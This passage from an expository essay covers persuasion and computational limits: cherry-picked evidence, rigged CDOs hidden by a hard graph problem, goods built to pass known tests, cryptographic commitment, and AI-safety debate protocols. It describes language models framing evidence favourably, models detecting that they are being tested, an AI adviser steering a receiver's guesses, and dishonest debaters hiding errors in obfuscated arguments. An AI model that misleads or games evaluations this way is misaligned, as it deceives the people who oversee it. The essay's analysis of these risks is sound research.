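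The receiver might instead ask whether any fact she has not seen could change her mind. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, gives the example of a lender who approves a loan because the applicant has a stable income and low debt. News of a recent default reverses the decision, and a guarantor reverses it again. Checking that no further disclosure can overturn an approval is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that no assignment of values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. However, Li found that two to four facts were enough to settle the verdict in simplified credit, income and medical data with 6 to 12 yes-or-no fields.

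### Learning without new facts

An older paper, *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005), gives a more convincing account of persuasion with public facts. In one of its examples, Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She can think of hardly any, and changes her mind. Bob has only pointed out a pattern in what she already knew.

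The formal model uses linear regression, which predicts one variable from a weighted sum of others. The task is to find $k$ variables that explain a given share of the variation in the outcome. This is NP-complete for every positive share, including a perfect fit. Checking a proposed set takes one regression, but choosing 13 variables out of 100 by exhaustive search takes about $7\times10^{15}$ regressions, or 22 years at ten million per second.

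Ann can test Bob's pattern against everything she knows, including cases he did not mention, so he cannot mislead her by leaving them out. But he can still choose which pattern to point out, and that pattern may be a coincidence. Aragones and colleagues suggest that two people with the same knowledge can disagree because they have noticed different patterns.

### Ordinary cherry-picking

Wojtowicz grants that cherry-picking is often easy. In one of his examples, a sender who wants to argue that some random measurements have a high average can simply report the highest ones.

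The same is true whenever the facts are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose four such facts multiply the odds of a defendant's guilt by 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%, the prosecutor should report only the first two facts, which raise it to 56%. Reporting all four would lower it to about 20%. With a thousand facts, the prosecutor would still only have to report those that multiply the odds by more than 1.

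A small fixed limit on how many facts the sender can report also makes the search easy. An applicant who may submit three letters of recommendation out of twenty has only 1,140 combinations to compare. The search is hard only when many facts interact and the sender has no such limit.

Selection is only one way to mislead with true facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found that language models with an institutional goal seldom omitted facts but tended to put favourable ones first and describe the evidence in more favourable language.

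### More computation but no private information

A sender with no private information can influence a receiver only if the receiver leaves out some of the public facts or cannot work out what they jointly imply. If the facts are independent, extra computing power adds little to this influence, because a simple ranking finds the best selection. If the facts interact, a sender with more computing power may find a combination that neither the receiver nor a weaker sender would have noticed.

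The same advantage can help the receiver. Suppose she has time to read only ten of a thousand public facts. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten, and finding ten that together rule out every world outside $E$ is NP-hard when the limit on how many she can read is part of the input. If a sender finds them, the receiver can check them. If they make her certain, the claim must be true, whatever the other 990 facts are and whatever the sender's motives. She has no such guarantee if they make her only 90% confident, because the other facts might disprove the claim.

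## How hard computations hide information from a receiver, or bind a sender

Encryption lets a sender make a signal harder to interpret without changing the information it contains, a possibility an earlier section left open. Suppose the prosecutor publishes the forensic result in encrypted form, along with the public encryption key. Only one result is consistent with what the judge sees, so a judge with unlimited computing power would have a posterior of 0 or 1, while a judge who cannot break the encryption stays at the prior of 0.3.

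This does not help the prosecutor, because the judge knows she cannot read the report and acquits, as she would have without it. Encryption may be more useful to someone who sells information. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) studies a data company that sells facts about web users to an advertiser, who may learn something and then leave without paying. Even a price can reveal information if it depends on what the company knows. The company sometimes earns most by alternating partial disclosures with payments. The paper points to possible connections with cryptography, and one open question is whether the company should deliver encrypted data first and sell the key later. The advertiser would then have to pay before reading the data, unless it could break the encryption.

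Hidden information does more harm when the receiver cannot tell that anything is hidden. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes such a case.

### Bad loans in public view

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans and divides the income into tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the income, so its holders lose money only if many of the loans fail. Economists had argued that pooling protects buyers from a bank that knows which loans are bad, because a few bad loans barely affect the senior tranche of a large pool. They assumed a single pool, but a bank that sells thousands of CDOs can use what it knows to decide which loans go into each one.

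In the model, the bank's loans fall into $N$ classes, for example by region and credit score. In a good class, each loan fails with probability 1/2, independently of the others. In a "lemon" class, every loan fails. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only that there are between 0 and $2n$ of them. The bank creates $M$ products, each containing $D$ loans from different classes. The simplest product, a binary CDO, pays a fixed amount unless more than $(D+b)/2$ of its loans fail, in which case it pays nothing.

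Take a product with 100 loans that pays unless more than 65 fail:

| Lemons among the 100 loans | Probability that the product pays nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 40 | 88% |

The first few lemons in a product hardly affect its payout, so the bank does best by concentrating them. Suppose it sells 10,000 of these products and 2% of its million loans are lemons. If it spreads the loans at random, about 18 products pay nothing, compared with about 450 if it puts 40 lemons into each of 500 products and none into the rest. The bank gains because it keeps whatever the loans earn beyond what the products pay out.

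Buyers can see which classes each product draws on. A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any is over-represented in some group of products. Random pooling almost never produces such a group, so she would catch the bank without knowing beforehand which classes are bad. But if the million loans form 20,000 classes, of which 400 are lemons, there are about $10^{850}$ sets to check.

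### Hiding the pattern

A buyer looking for a faster method can draw the portfolio as a graph, with a node for each class and each product, and connect a product to a class if it contains a loan from that class. The rigged products and the lemon classes then form a dense subgraph, a group of nodes with unusually many connections between them. Finding this subgraph is related to the planted clique problem from the section on public signals.

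The bank needs no more computing power than the buyer. It can easily pick some products at random and fill them with lemons, while the buyer has to search for a pattern that the bank already knows.

The bank also has to avoid rigging too much. In the example, a rigged product would share at least four classes with about 300 other products, while an ordinary one would do so with fewer than 20, so a buyer could find the rigged products just by comparing products in pairs.

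Arora and colleagues therefore assume that the pattern is undetectable only within certain limits. If the bank puts $d$ extra lemons into each of $m$ products, with $d$ of order $\sqrt D$, the main condition is

$$\left(\frac{md^2}{n}\right)^2\ll\frac{MD^2}{N}$$

The densest subgraph assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a rigged portfolio from a random one when this condition and some further conditions on size hold. If the first condition is treated as an exact inequality, the example can have at most nine rigged products, which would add only about eight failures. Arora and colleagues write that most of their asymptotic effects are significant when the quantities are in the thousands, but this calculation suggests that a large hidden loss may need a much larger market.

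The shorter 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes the assumption as more specialised than P ≠ NP. Arora and colleagues chose its limits to match the best algorithms known at the time, and better algorithms would reduce how much rigging a bank could hide. The assumption has some support from cryptography, where Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson had proposed basing encryption on a similar problem.

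An honest bank would also struggle to prove that it had not rigged its products, because there is probably no short general proof that a graph contains no dense subgraph. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the bank rigged the products even after they lose money, which also makes the theory hard to test against historical data. The best-known allegation of this kind came in 2010, though it did not involve a hard computation. US regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against mortgages help select the ones behind a product called Abacus. The buyers did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and they lost almost \$1 billion.

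### What buyers and sellers lose

Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the "lemon cost", the fall in the products' total expected payoff when the number of lemon classes rises from 0 to $2n$ and the seller places the lemons as harmfully as possible. A buyer with unlimited computation can insist on a portfolio with no rigged group, but a polynomial-time buyer cannot. The table gives the lemon cost for both buyers, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. A CDO² is a CDO whose underlying assets are CDOs.

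| What the bank sells | Unlimited buyer | Polynomial-time buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, without pooling | $n$ | $n$ |
| Binary CDOs | $nN/(M\sqrt D)$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
| CDOs with tranches | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |
| Binary CDO² | Close to 0 | $N/4$ |
| CDO² with tranches | Close to 0 | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |

For binary CDOs, if $N$ is much larger than $M$ but much smaller than $M\sqrt D$, pooling makes the cost smaller than $n$ for an unlimited buyer and larger than $n$ for a limited one. The limited buyer would be better off buying the loans directly. This reversal depends on the all-or-nothing payment. In ordinary CDOs, where losses beyond the threshold only reduce the payment, the cost stays below $n$ for both buyers because $MD$ is larger than $N$. Pooling still helps the limited buyer, though less than it could.

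A buyer with limited computing power who understands the danger will assume every portfolio is rigged and offer less, so sellers with fewer lemons also lose. In one example, a seller values a dollar of future income at 90 cents and has an average number of lemons, which is a tenth of all classes. The seller loses 9% of the portfolio's maximum value by selling nothing, about 6.2% by selling the loans directly, and 1% by selling a single CDO. Selling many binary CDOs loses 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% if they don't. The two binary CDO figures rest on illustrative product values, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

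### Taking the pattern out of the seller's hands

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) limits the damage by fixing the graph in advance. A regulator could require a particular graph, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers. The seller still decides which asset goes in which position, but buyers can easily check that the products follow the graph.

The graph must be an expander, which means any small set of assets appears in nearly as many different products as possible. Suppose each asset appears in ten products, and any three assets appear in at least 27 different products. Wherever the seller puts three lemons, at least 24 products contain exactly one of them, so the seller cannot concentrate them much.

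Suppose each asset appears in $d$ products and any $\ell$ assets appear in at least $(d-\Delta)\ell$ different products. If a good asset is worth $\delta$ more than a lemon on average, rearranging $\ell$ lemons changes the total expected value of a given tranche by at most $2\Delta\ell\delta$. Without this expansion condition, the obvious bound is $d\ell\delta$. Zuckerman's proof needs no unproved assumption, and it allows the assets to depend on common factors such as the state of the economy.

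The guarantee covers only portfolios with fewer than one lemon per product on average, while the bank in the example had two. It also requires a graph proven to be a good expander. Most random graphs are excellent expanders, but it seems hard to certify any particular one, for much the same reason that it is hard to rule out a hidden dense subgraph. Zuckerman's explicitly constructed graphs have weaker guarantees. For 10,000 products with each class appearing in 50, the formula gives no useful protection against even one lemon class. Zuckerman leaves the CDO² for future work.

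### Goods built to pass the test

A seller who knows how a buyer will test the goods can still deceive her. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) begins with the example of Volkswagen, which fitted small diesel cars with engines that ran more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road. It also cites reports that Fiat engines turned off their emission controls after 22 minutes, when the German test lasted 20. Regulators had full access to the cars but could test only a few of the infinitely many possible driving conditions.

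Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that no finite test is safe if the seller knows it. Suppose a product must give the right answer to infinitely many inputs. The seller can pass the test perfectly with a product that stores the right answers to the test inputs and gives a wrong answer to every other input. A test score is normally good evidence about a machine-learning model, but only if the developer built the model without knowing the test.

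The buyer could write a new test for each product, which is expensive, or test everyone on the same day. The SAT, a US college admissions exam, had seven versions for 1.8 million students in 2017. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose keeping the test secret so the buyer can reuse it. With secure computation, the buyer supplies the test, the seller supplies the model, and a cryptographic protocol calculates the score without showing either party the other's input. The buyer then cannot copy the model or write a test designed to fail it.

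The scores still leak information, because a seller can submit many slightly different models and learn from the results. The proposed protocol therefore reports only "pass" or "fail" and adds random noise to borderline cases. This lets $n$ test cases assess about $n^2$ models, up to logarithmic factors, even if sellers choose each model based on earlier results.

Because the proof's constants are large, the formula requires about 1.4 million test cases for a buyer who wants to be 95% sure of passing every model at least 20 percentage points above the pass mark and failing every model at least 20 points below it. These cases must also be a random sample of the situations the buyer cares about. If they look different from real use, a model could detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did, even if the seller doesn't know any particular case.

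### A draw that the sender cannot see

Secure computation can also bind a sender to a signalling scheme. Azar's main example is a regulator who publishes the results of bank stress tests. The best policy may be partly random, because publishing everything might start a run on a bank and publishing nothing would let weak banks escape discipline.

Suppose a bank is sound with probability 0.8, and depositors withdraw their money unless they think the probability is at least 0.9. A regulator who wants them to stay should pass every sound bank and 4/9 of weak ones. A pass then raises the probability of soundness to exactly 0.9, and depositors stay 89% of the time.

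The scheme needs a random draw for each weak bank, and the regulator has a reason to tamper with it. If the regulator could secretly draw up to three times and publish the first pass, 83% of weak banks would pass. A bank that passed would then be sound with a probability of only 0.83, so depositors who understood this would withdraw. As the first section explained, certifying that each draw is genuine would not prevent secret redraws.

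Depositors cannot make the draw either. If they knew the draw was one of the 4/9 that pass every bank, they would learn nothing from a pass and would withdraw. They would stay only when the draw was strict and the bank was sound, which happens 44% of the time.

Azar therefore defines a mechanism with an imaginary mediator, who draws the state from the prior and shows it to the sender, then draws a signal from the announced scheme and shows it to the receiver. The sender learns only what the state and the scheme imply about the signal, and the receiver learns only what the signal implies about the state. A real protocol implements this mechanism if, except with negligible probability, no polynomial-time party can gain anything by cheating that it could not gain with the mediator.

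No protocol can force the regulator to take part. In a second version, the regulator sees the bank's condition and can stop the process before the draw, but everyone can see if it does. In the example, a sound bank always passes, so depositors would take a refusal as a sign that the bank is weak. A regulator with a weak bank would therefore do better to accept the 4/9 chance of a pass.

### Why commitment needs cryptography

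Azar proves that this mechanism is equivalent to secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute any efficiently computable function of their private data while revealing only the agreed outputs. A simple task called random oblivious transfer connects the two. The sender gets two random strings, $X_0$ and $X_1$, and the receiver gets a random bit $B$ and the string $X_B$. The sender does not learn $B$, and the receiver does not learn the other string.

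Random oblivious transfer is a persuasion problem. The state is a pair of strings, and the signalling scheme reveals one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Anyone who can run this scheme without the sender learning the signal can therefore perform random oblivious transfer.

For the other direction, suppose the sender has two messages, $M_0$ and $M_1$, and the receiver wants to read $M_b$ without revealing $b$. After a random oblivious transfer, the receiver sends $d=b\oplus B$, where $\oplus$ is addition without carrying. This looks like a coin toss to the sender, who does not know $B$. The sender replies with

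$$C_0=M_d\oplus X_0,\qquad C_1=M_{1\oplus d}\oplus X_1$$

The receiver knows only $X_B$, so she can unlock only $C_B$, which contains $M_b$. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that two parties who can transfer messages this way can carry out any efficient two-party computation securely. That includes the mediator's job in Azar's definition, provided a fast program can sample the states and signals.

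The equivalence applies to a mechanism that can run any scheme, but some schemes have weaker requirements. If a scheme involves no randomness, such as the interval schemes that Chen, Lin and colleagues call explainable, the sender can work out the signal from the state, so there is no random draw to hide. Cryptography cannot establish that a bank's accounts are true, so the regulator still needs auditors.

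Limits on computation were an obstacle in most of the earlier sections, but here they make commitment possible, because a regulator with unlimited computing power could work out the hidden draw.

### The cryptographic announcements of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

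Azar's equivalence is a proved theorem, so no attack can refute it. But using the mechanism requires secure oblivious transfer, and every known way to build that from messages alone relies on an unproved assumption. The older constructions assume that factoring large numbers is hard, or that solving the Diffie–Hellman problem is, which is closely related to the security of elliptic-curve cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery. Prince advised people to assume that it affects anything that uses RSA, which relies on factoring, or elliptic curves. His account of what is affected is unofficial, but it is reason enough not to build a new commitment system on those assumptions.

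Azar also mentions a newer basis, learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations after someone has added small random errors. It belongs to a family called lattice problems. The announced weaknesses do not concern this family, but Anthropic had separately reported an attack on part of it in November. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs a large quantum computer, applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, and is far too slow to threaten current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. CIRG also notes that the refutation of ETH led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices. Ordinary learning with errors lacks this structure, so it is the safest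 of the foundations Azar lists.

| Conclusion | Unproved assumption | After the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time buyers cannot detect rigged CDOs | Densest subgraph | Not mentioned |
| A fixed expander graph limits rigging | None | Unaffected |
| A seller can build goods to pass any known finite test | None | Unaffected |
| Hiding the draw is equivalent to secure two-party computation | None | Unaffected |
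| Two parties can hide a draw, or a test, with no trusted third party | Factoring, Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors | First two in doubt; learning with errors still stands |

No one has publicly linked the densest subgraph problem to the discovery. But the two companies are withholding their methods, so their silence is only weak evidence that the assumption holds. If the assumption were false, buyers would benefit, because they could check a portfolio for rigged products before paying.

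A break in the cryptography behind Azar's mechanism would have the opposite effect, and its timing would matter. If the regulator learned the draw only after depositors had received the result, it would be too late to change anything. But the bank's accounts have to stay secret for longer, because with some protocols a depositor who kept the messages could break the encryption years later and learn more about the bank than the stress test was meant to reveal.

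## The polynomial-time referee and two competing provers

The committee with the project budget had no quick way to tell whether its adviser had recommended the best affordable set. A second adviser with the opposite interest gives it one. If the first recommends A and D, worth 11.8, the second can answer with B and C, worth 13, and the committee only has to add up two short lists. If the second adviser can find the best set and wants to win, but offers no alternative, the committee can conclude that the recommendation cannot be improved.

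Complexity theorists call the decision-maker the referee, or verifier, and limit it to polynomial time. The parties who argue are provers and have unlimited computing power. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, compare them to two lawyers who know every detail of a case and a judge with little time. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts and the other wants to fool him, but the judge does not know which is which.

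### From one answer to an argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose the same arrangement for supervising AI. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. To see what a limited judge could decide, they replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and lengthen the debate one statement at a time.

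With no statements, $H$ has to answer the question $q$ alone, so it can settle only problems in P. If one prover may offer a proof, $H$ only has to check it, which covers problems in NP. For example, a prover can show that some affordable set is worth at least 13 by naming one.

Now let one prover, Alice, make a statement $x$ and the other, Bob, reply with $y$. Alice can win if she has a statement that survives every reply:

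$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

"Does some best set include project A?" is a question of this kind. Alice names a set that includes A, and Bob tries to name a better one. Longer debates add alternations between "there is" and "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the referee can decide every problem in PSPACE.

The formula game from the first section shows why, since every problem in PSPACE can be recast as such a game. The referee asks both provers which side wins. If they disagree, it tells each to play the side it named, and evaluates the formula at the end. The prover who was right has a winning strategy, so it wins the game by following it.

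Feige and colleagues give this protocol for any game that ends after polynomially many moves. They extend it to larger groups of provers in which at least one is honest. The referee picks two who disagree, makes them play, discards the loser and repeats.

Debates of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out the result of perfect play using polynomial memory, as in the formula game. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits the equivalence to Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer.

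Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her numbers must add up to seven. She says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the false half, and she has to split that half in the same way. After four splits she is left claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the referee tests it.

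A false total always has at least one false part, so Bob can always point to one. For the primes below $2^{100}$, a hundred splits are enough, and the referee needs only a hundred additions and one primality test. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{50}$ steps, or roughly a quadrillion.

The referee can check a long simulation in the same way. Alice states the simulation's state at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. The complete case for an answer may be an exponentially large tree of points and replies, but the debate follows only one path through it.

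### What the referee may hide

In the debates so far, everyone sees every message. In a refereed game, the referee talks to each prover separately and can toss coins that neither prover sees. One prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no". Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, sets out the two conditions that the referee's procedure must meet, here with an allowed error of one third:

- If the correct answer is yes, the yes-prover has a strategy that makes the referee accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever the no-prover does.
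- If the correct answer is no, the no-prover has a strategy that makes the referee reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the yes-prover does.

The referee can reduce the error from one in three to less than one in a thousand by playing the game 101 times in a row and taking a majority vote.

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that the power of private messages depends on the number of rounds. If the referee asks each prover one private question and then decides, it can again solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can solve everything in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It cannot do more, because the tree of possible plays has at most exponential size, and Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had found an algorithm that solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

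EXP certainly contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so the referee's advantage here does not depend on any conjecture.

The halving method does not work for EXP because an exponential-time computation may also use exponential memory, and then Alice cannot write down the halfway state for Bob to dispute. Feige and Kilian's proof instead uses a variant of arithmetisation, which turns logical statements into polynomials so that the referee can test claims at random points. Secrecy helps because a prover that does not know what the referee asked the other cannot tailor its lies to that question.

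| What each prover sees | Referee's coins | Rounds | What the referee can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | Allowed, but add nothing | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Only its own exchange with the referee | Secret | One | PSPACE |
| Only its own exchange with the referee | Secret | Polynomially many | EXP |
| As above, but the yes-prover forgets earlier rounds | Allowed | Polynomially many | NEXP |
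| As above, but the no-prover forgets earlier rounds | Allowed | Polynomially many | coNEXP |

NEXP is the version of NP in which a proof can be exponentially long, and coNEXP contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Feigenbaum, Koller and Peter Shor proved the two results on forgetful provers. A forgetful prover resembles witnesses in separate rooms, because the referee can ask related questions and compare the answers.

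If the referee tosses its coins in public, the class falls back to PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes. Less is known about games with a few rounds. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, lists the power of games with any fixed number of turns above two as an open problem, counting a question and its answer as two turns.

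The order in which the provers speak can matter. Feige and colleagues show that secret coins add nothing if the liar sees each of the honest prover's messages before choosing its own. If the honest prover sees the liar's message first, the referee can get the right answer to any yes-or-no question. The referee asks each prover for one bit and concludes "yes" if the bits differ, so the honest prover can choose its bit to make the conclusion correct. But a referee who can arrange for the honest prover to speak second usually already knows which prover is honest.

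### Reading 23 bits

A polynomial-time referee may still have to read far more than a person could. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore study debate query complexity in *Debate is efficient with your time*. This is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right answer. The judge can choose where to look next based on the bits already read, and the prover who is right plays perfectly.

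Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with about a million gates ($2^{20}$) computes the answer from the input. Each gate combines two earlier values by a simple rule, such as AND, and everyone knows how the circuit is wired. Alice claims the output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes out the value of every gate, about a million bits in all.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. Naming one gate out of $2^{20}$ takes 20 bits.
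3. The referee reads those 20 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes 23 bits.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong. He also wins if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there, since that contradicts her own claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice wrote 0 for an AND gate whose inputs are both 1, for example, the referee can see the error immediately. One check is enough because the output must be correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs. So if Alice wrote 0 when the true output is 1, at least one gate's value does not follow from its inputs, and Bob can name that gate. If the true output is 0 and she wrote out the computation honestly, every gate Bob could name will pass. Alice has to finish writing before Bob speaks, since otherwise she could adjust her values to suit his challenge.

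To cover all of PSPACE, the provers first hold an ordinary debate. The referee's procedure for judging that debate is itself a computation, which a circuit with some number $m$ of gates can carry out. Instead of running it, the referee has Alice write out its gates and Bob name an error. It then reads $\log_2 m+3$ bits rather than the whole debate. Since $m$ is polynomial in the input length $n$, this is of order $\log n$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so that

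$$\text{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\ \mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

where $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$ is the debate query complexity of $f$. The suffix "/poly" means that the referee may also use a table of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

According to the paper's conclusion, the referee reads about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. That is too optimistic in general, because the theorem allows any constant multiple of $\log n$. If the circuit for judging the debate has $n^3$ gates, the referee reads 63 bits, which is still very little.

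No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge that reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than $2^\ell$ positions it could look at. These must include all $n$ input bits, so $\ell$ has to exceed $\log_2 n$, which is about 20 for a million bits. A judge that tosses coins and accepts an error probability of one third can read at most about three fewer bits.

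This limit is consistent with an older theorem that appears to contradict it, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the input bits the referee reads, while the older theorem counts only bits of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, prove that a referee who can read the whole input and flip about $\log n$ coins can decide any problem in PSPACE from a constant number of bits of the debate. They compare the referee to a voter who hears only a few random sound bites from an election debate. The provers write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any lie over so many bits that a small sample is likely to reveal it.

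### Two kinds of ignorance

The referee and the Bayesian receiver both depend on better-informed parties, but almost everything else about their situations differs.

| | Bayesian receiver | Polynomial-time referee |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits to a rule | The sender, to a signalling scheme | The referee, to a procedure for questioning the provers and naming a winner |
| Prior | Shared by sender and receiver | None |
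| Guarantee | An expected payoff, averaged over the states | The right answer on every input, except for a small error from the coin tosses |
| Interests | The sender's may match the receiver's, oppose them or neither | The provers' are exactly opposed to each other |
| Result of optimal play | The sender's best payoff, with possibly no gain for the receiver | The correct answer |

Under the prosecutor's best scheme, an innocent defendant has a 3/7 chance of conviction. The judge accepts this because her verdicts are still right as often as they would be if she acquitted everyone. In a refereed game, accuracy on some inputs cannot make up for errors on others. The error probability must be at most 1/3 on every input, and the referee can make it arbitrarily small by repeating the game.

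This is possible because the provers have opposing interests. A single sender whose interests are exactly opposed to the receiver's has no reason to reveal anything useful, but with two opposing provers, one of them benefits from the truth whichever answer is correct.

However, the referee lacks only the computing power to work out an answer that the input already determines, while the judge in the prosecutor's case lacks a fact about the world. If two lawyers simply assert "guilty" and "innocent", her estimate of the probability of guilt stays at 30%. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. Opposing provers can show what the available evidence implies, but they cannot replace the investigation that produces it.

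### What a single adviser leaves the receiver

A single adviser that chooses the scheme best for itself may leave the receiver with very little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, measure how little in a model where the adviser is an AI. The state is a string of $n$ bits. The AI sees all of them and commits to a signalling scheme, and the receiver then guesses every bit. She gets one point for each correct guess, and the AI gets one point for each bit she guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right.

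Let $R_0$ be the receiver's expected score if she guesses from the prior alone. Let $R_{\max}$ be the highest expected score she can get under any scheme that is optimal for the AI. With a single bit, where 1 means guilty and 0 means innocent, this is the prosecutor's problem. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, $R_0$ and $R_{\max}$ are both 0.7.

If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one separately, and the receiver again gains nothing, so $R_{\max}=R_0$. A judge with ten unrelated defendants, each with a 30% chance of being guilty, can expect seven correct verdicts with or without the AI's advice.

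For an arbitrary prior, Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R_{\max}\le\frac{n+R_0}{2}$$

Full disclosure would give her a score of $n$, so she gets at most half of the gain from full disclosure. She can always guess at least half of the bits correctly on average, so her score can rise by a factor of at most 3/2.

The proof adds the two parties' scores. A guess of 1 earns them two points in total if the bit is 1 and one point if it is 0. A guess of 0 earns them at most one point. If $P$ is the expected number of ones in the state, their expected combined score is at most $n+P$, so the receiver can expect at most $n+P$ minus what the AI can secure for itself.

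The AI can always secure a fair amount by using a decoy. It draws a second state at random from the prior and shows the receiver both states without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so with ties broken in the AI's favour, she guesses 1 wherever either state has a 1. If a bit has prior probability $p$ of being 1, she guesses 1 for it with probability $2p-p^2$, or 0.51 for $p=0.3$. This is always at least halfway between $p$, the AI's payoff from full disclosure, and $\min(2p,1)$, the most it could get for that bit. Subtracting this amount from $n+P$ gives the bound.

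The receiver can gain when the bits are correlated, because the AI must then use one message to influence all her guesses, like a public signal to many voters. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which her score from the prior alone is 3.1. If the AI could optimise each bit separately, it would expect 5.8 guesses of 1, but no scheme for the whole string gives it more than 5. The receiver gains the 0.8 that the AI loses, which raises her score to 3.9, a factor of 39/31. One of the AI's four signals, sent 40% of the time, reveals that the first bit is 0, although the AI would rather have her guess 1. The largest possible factor is still unknown, but it lies between 39/31 (about 1.26) and 1.5.

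Weak correlation does not help her much. Suppose every state is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Her gain is then at most $\eta n$, which is half a bit when there are ten bits and $\eta=0.05$.

These bounds apply to an adviser who wants as many ones as possible regardless of the truth. An adviser whose interests were closer to the receiver's could do much more for her. Several advisers with different biases might also help her more. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Natalie Collina and colleagues, who show that competition can serve a receiver about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, if some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the receiver's own. An adviser who wants ones and a rival who wants zeros do not meet this condition, because neither payoff depends on the true bits.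 Competition might still help, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

### The winning reply

The referee's guarantees all assume that the prover who is right can find a winning reply at every turn. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, state this as an assumption that this prover is honest and follows the protocol.

How much work this takes depends on the question. For the circuit with a million gates, Bob only has to recompute each gate, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. Kol and Raz suggest a practical use in which a client gives the same computation to two competing cloud services and can trust the result if at least one is reliable. In their protocol, the honest service runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

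Counting the primes below $2^{100}$ is harder, because Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. For the hardest problems in PSPACE or EXP, the honest prover may need more computation than any machine could perform.

Irving and colleagues base their proposal for AI debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a question for experiments and present their complexity results only as analogies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 protocol works for provers with unlimited computing power but can fail when both debaters have equal, limited power. A debater may be sure that the opponent's output is wrong but be unable to find the faulty gate, and the opponent then wins under the referee's rule.

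## Debaters with limited computation and arguments nobody can check

A real debater is a trained model with limited computation. It can still catch any error if it can recompute every step of its opponent's argument, as Bob does with the million-gate circuit. Catching errors becomes difficult when the full argument is too long to write out, because the debaters can then explore only a small part of it.

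Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

### An error that neither side can find

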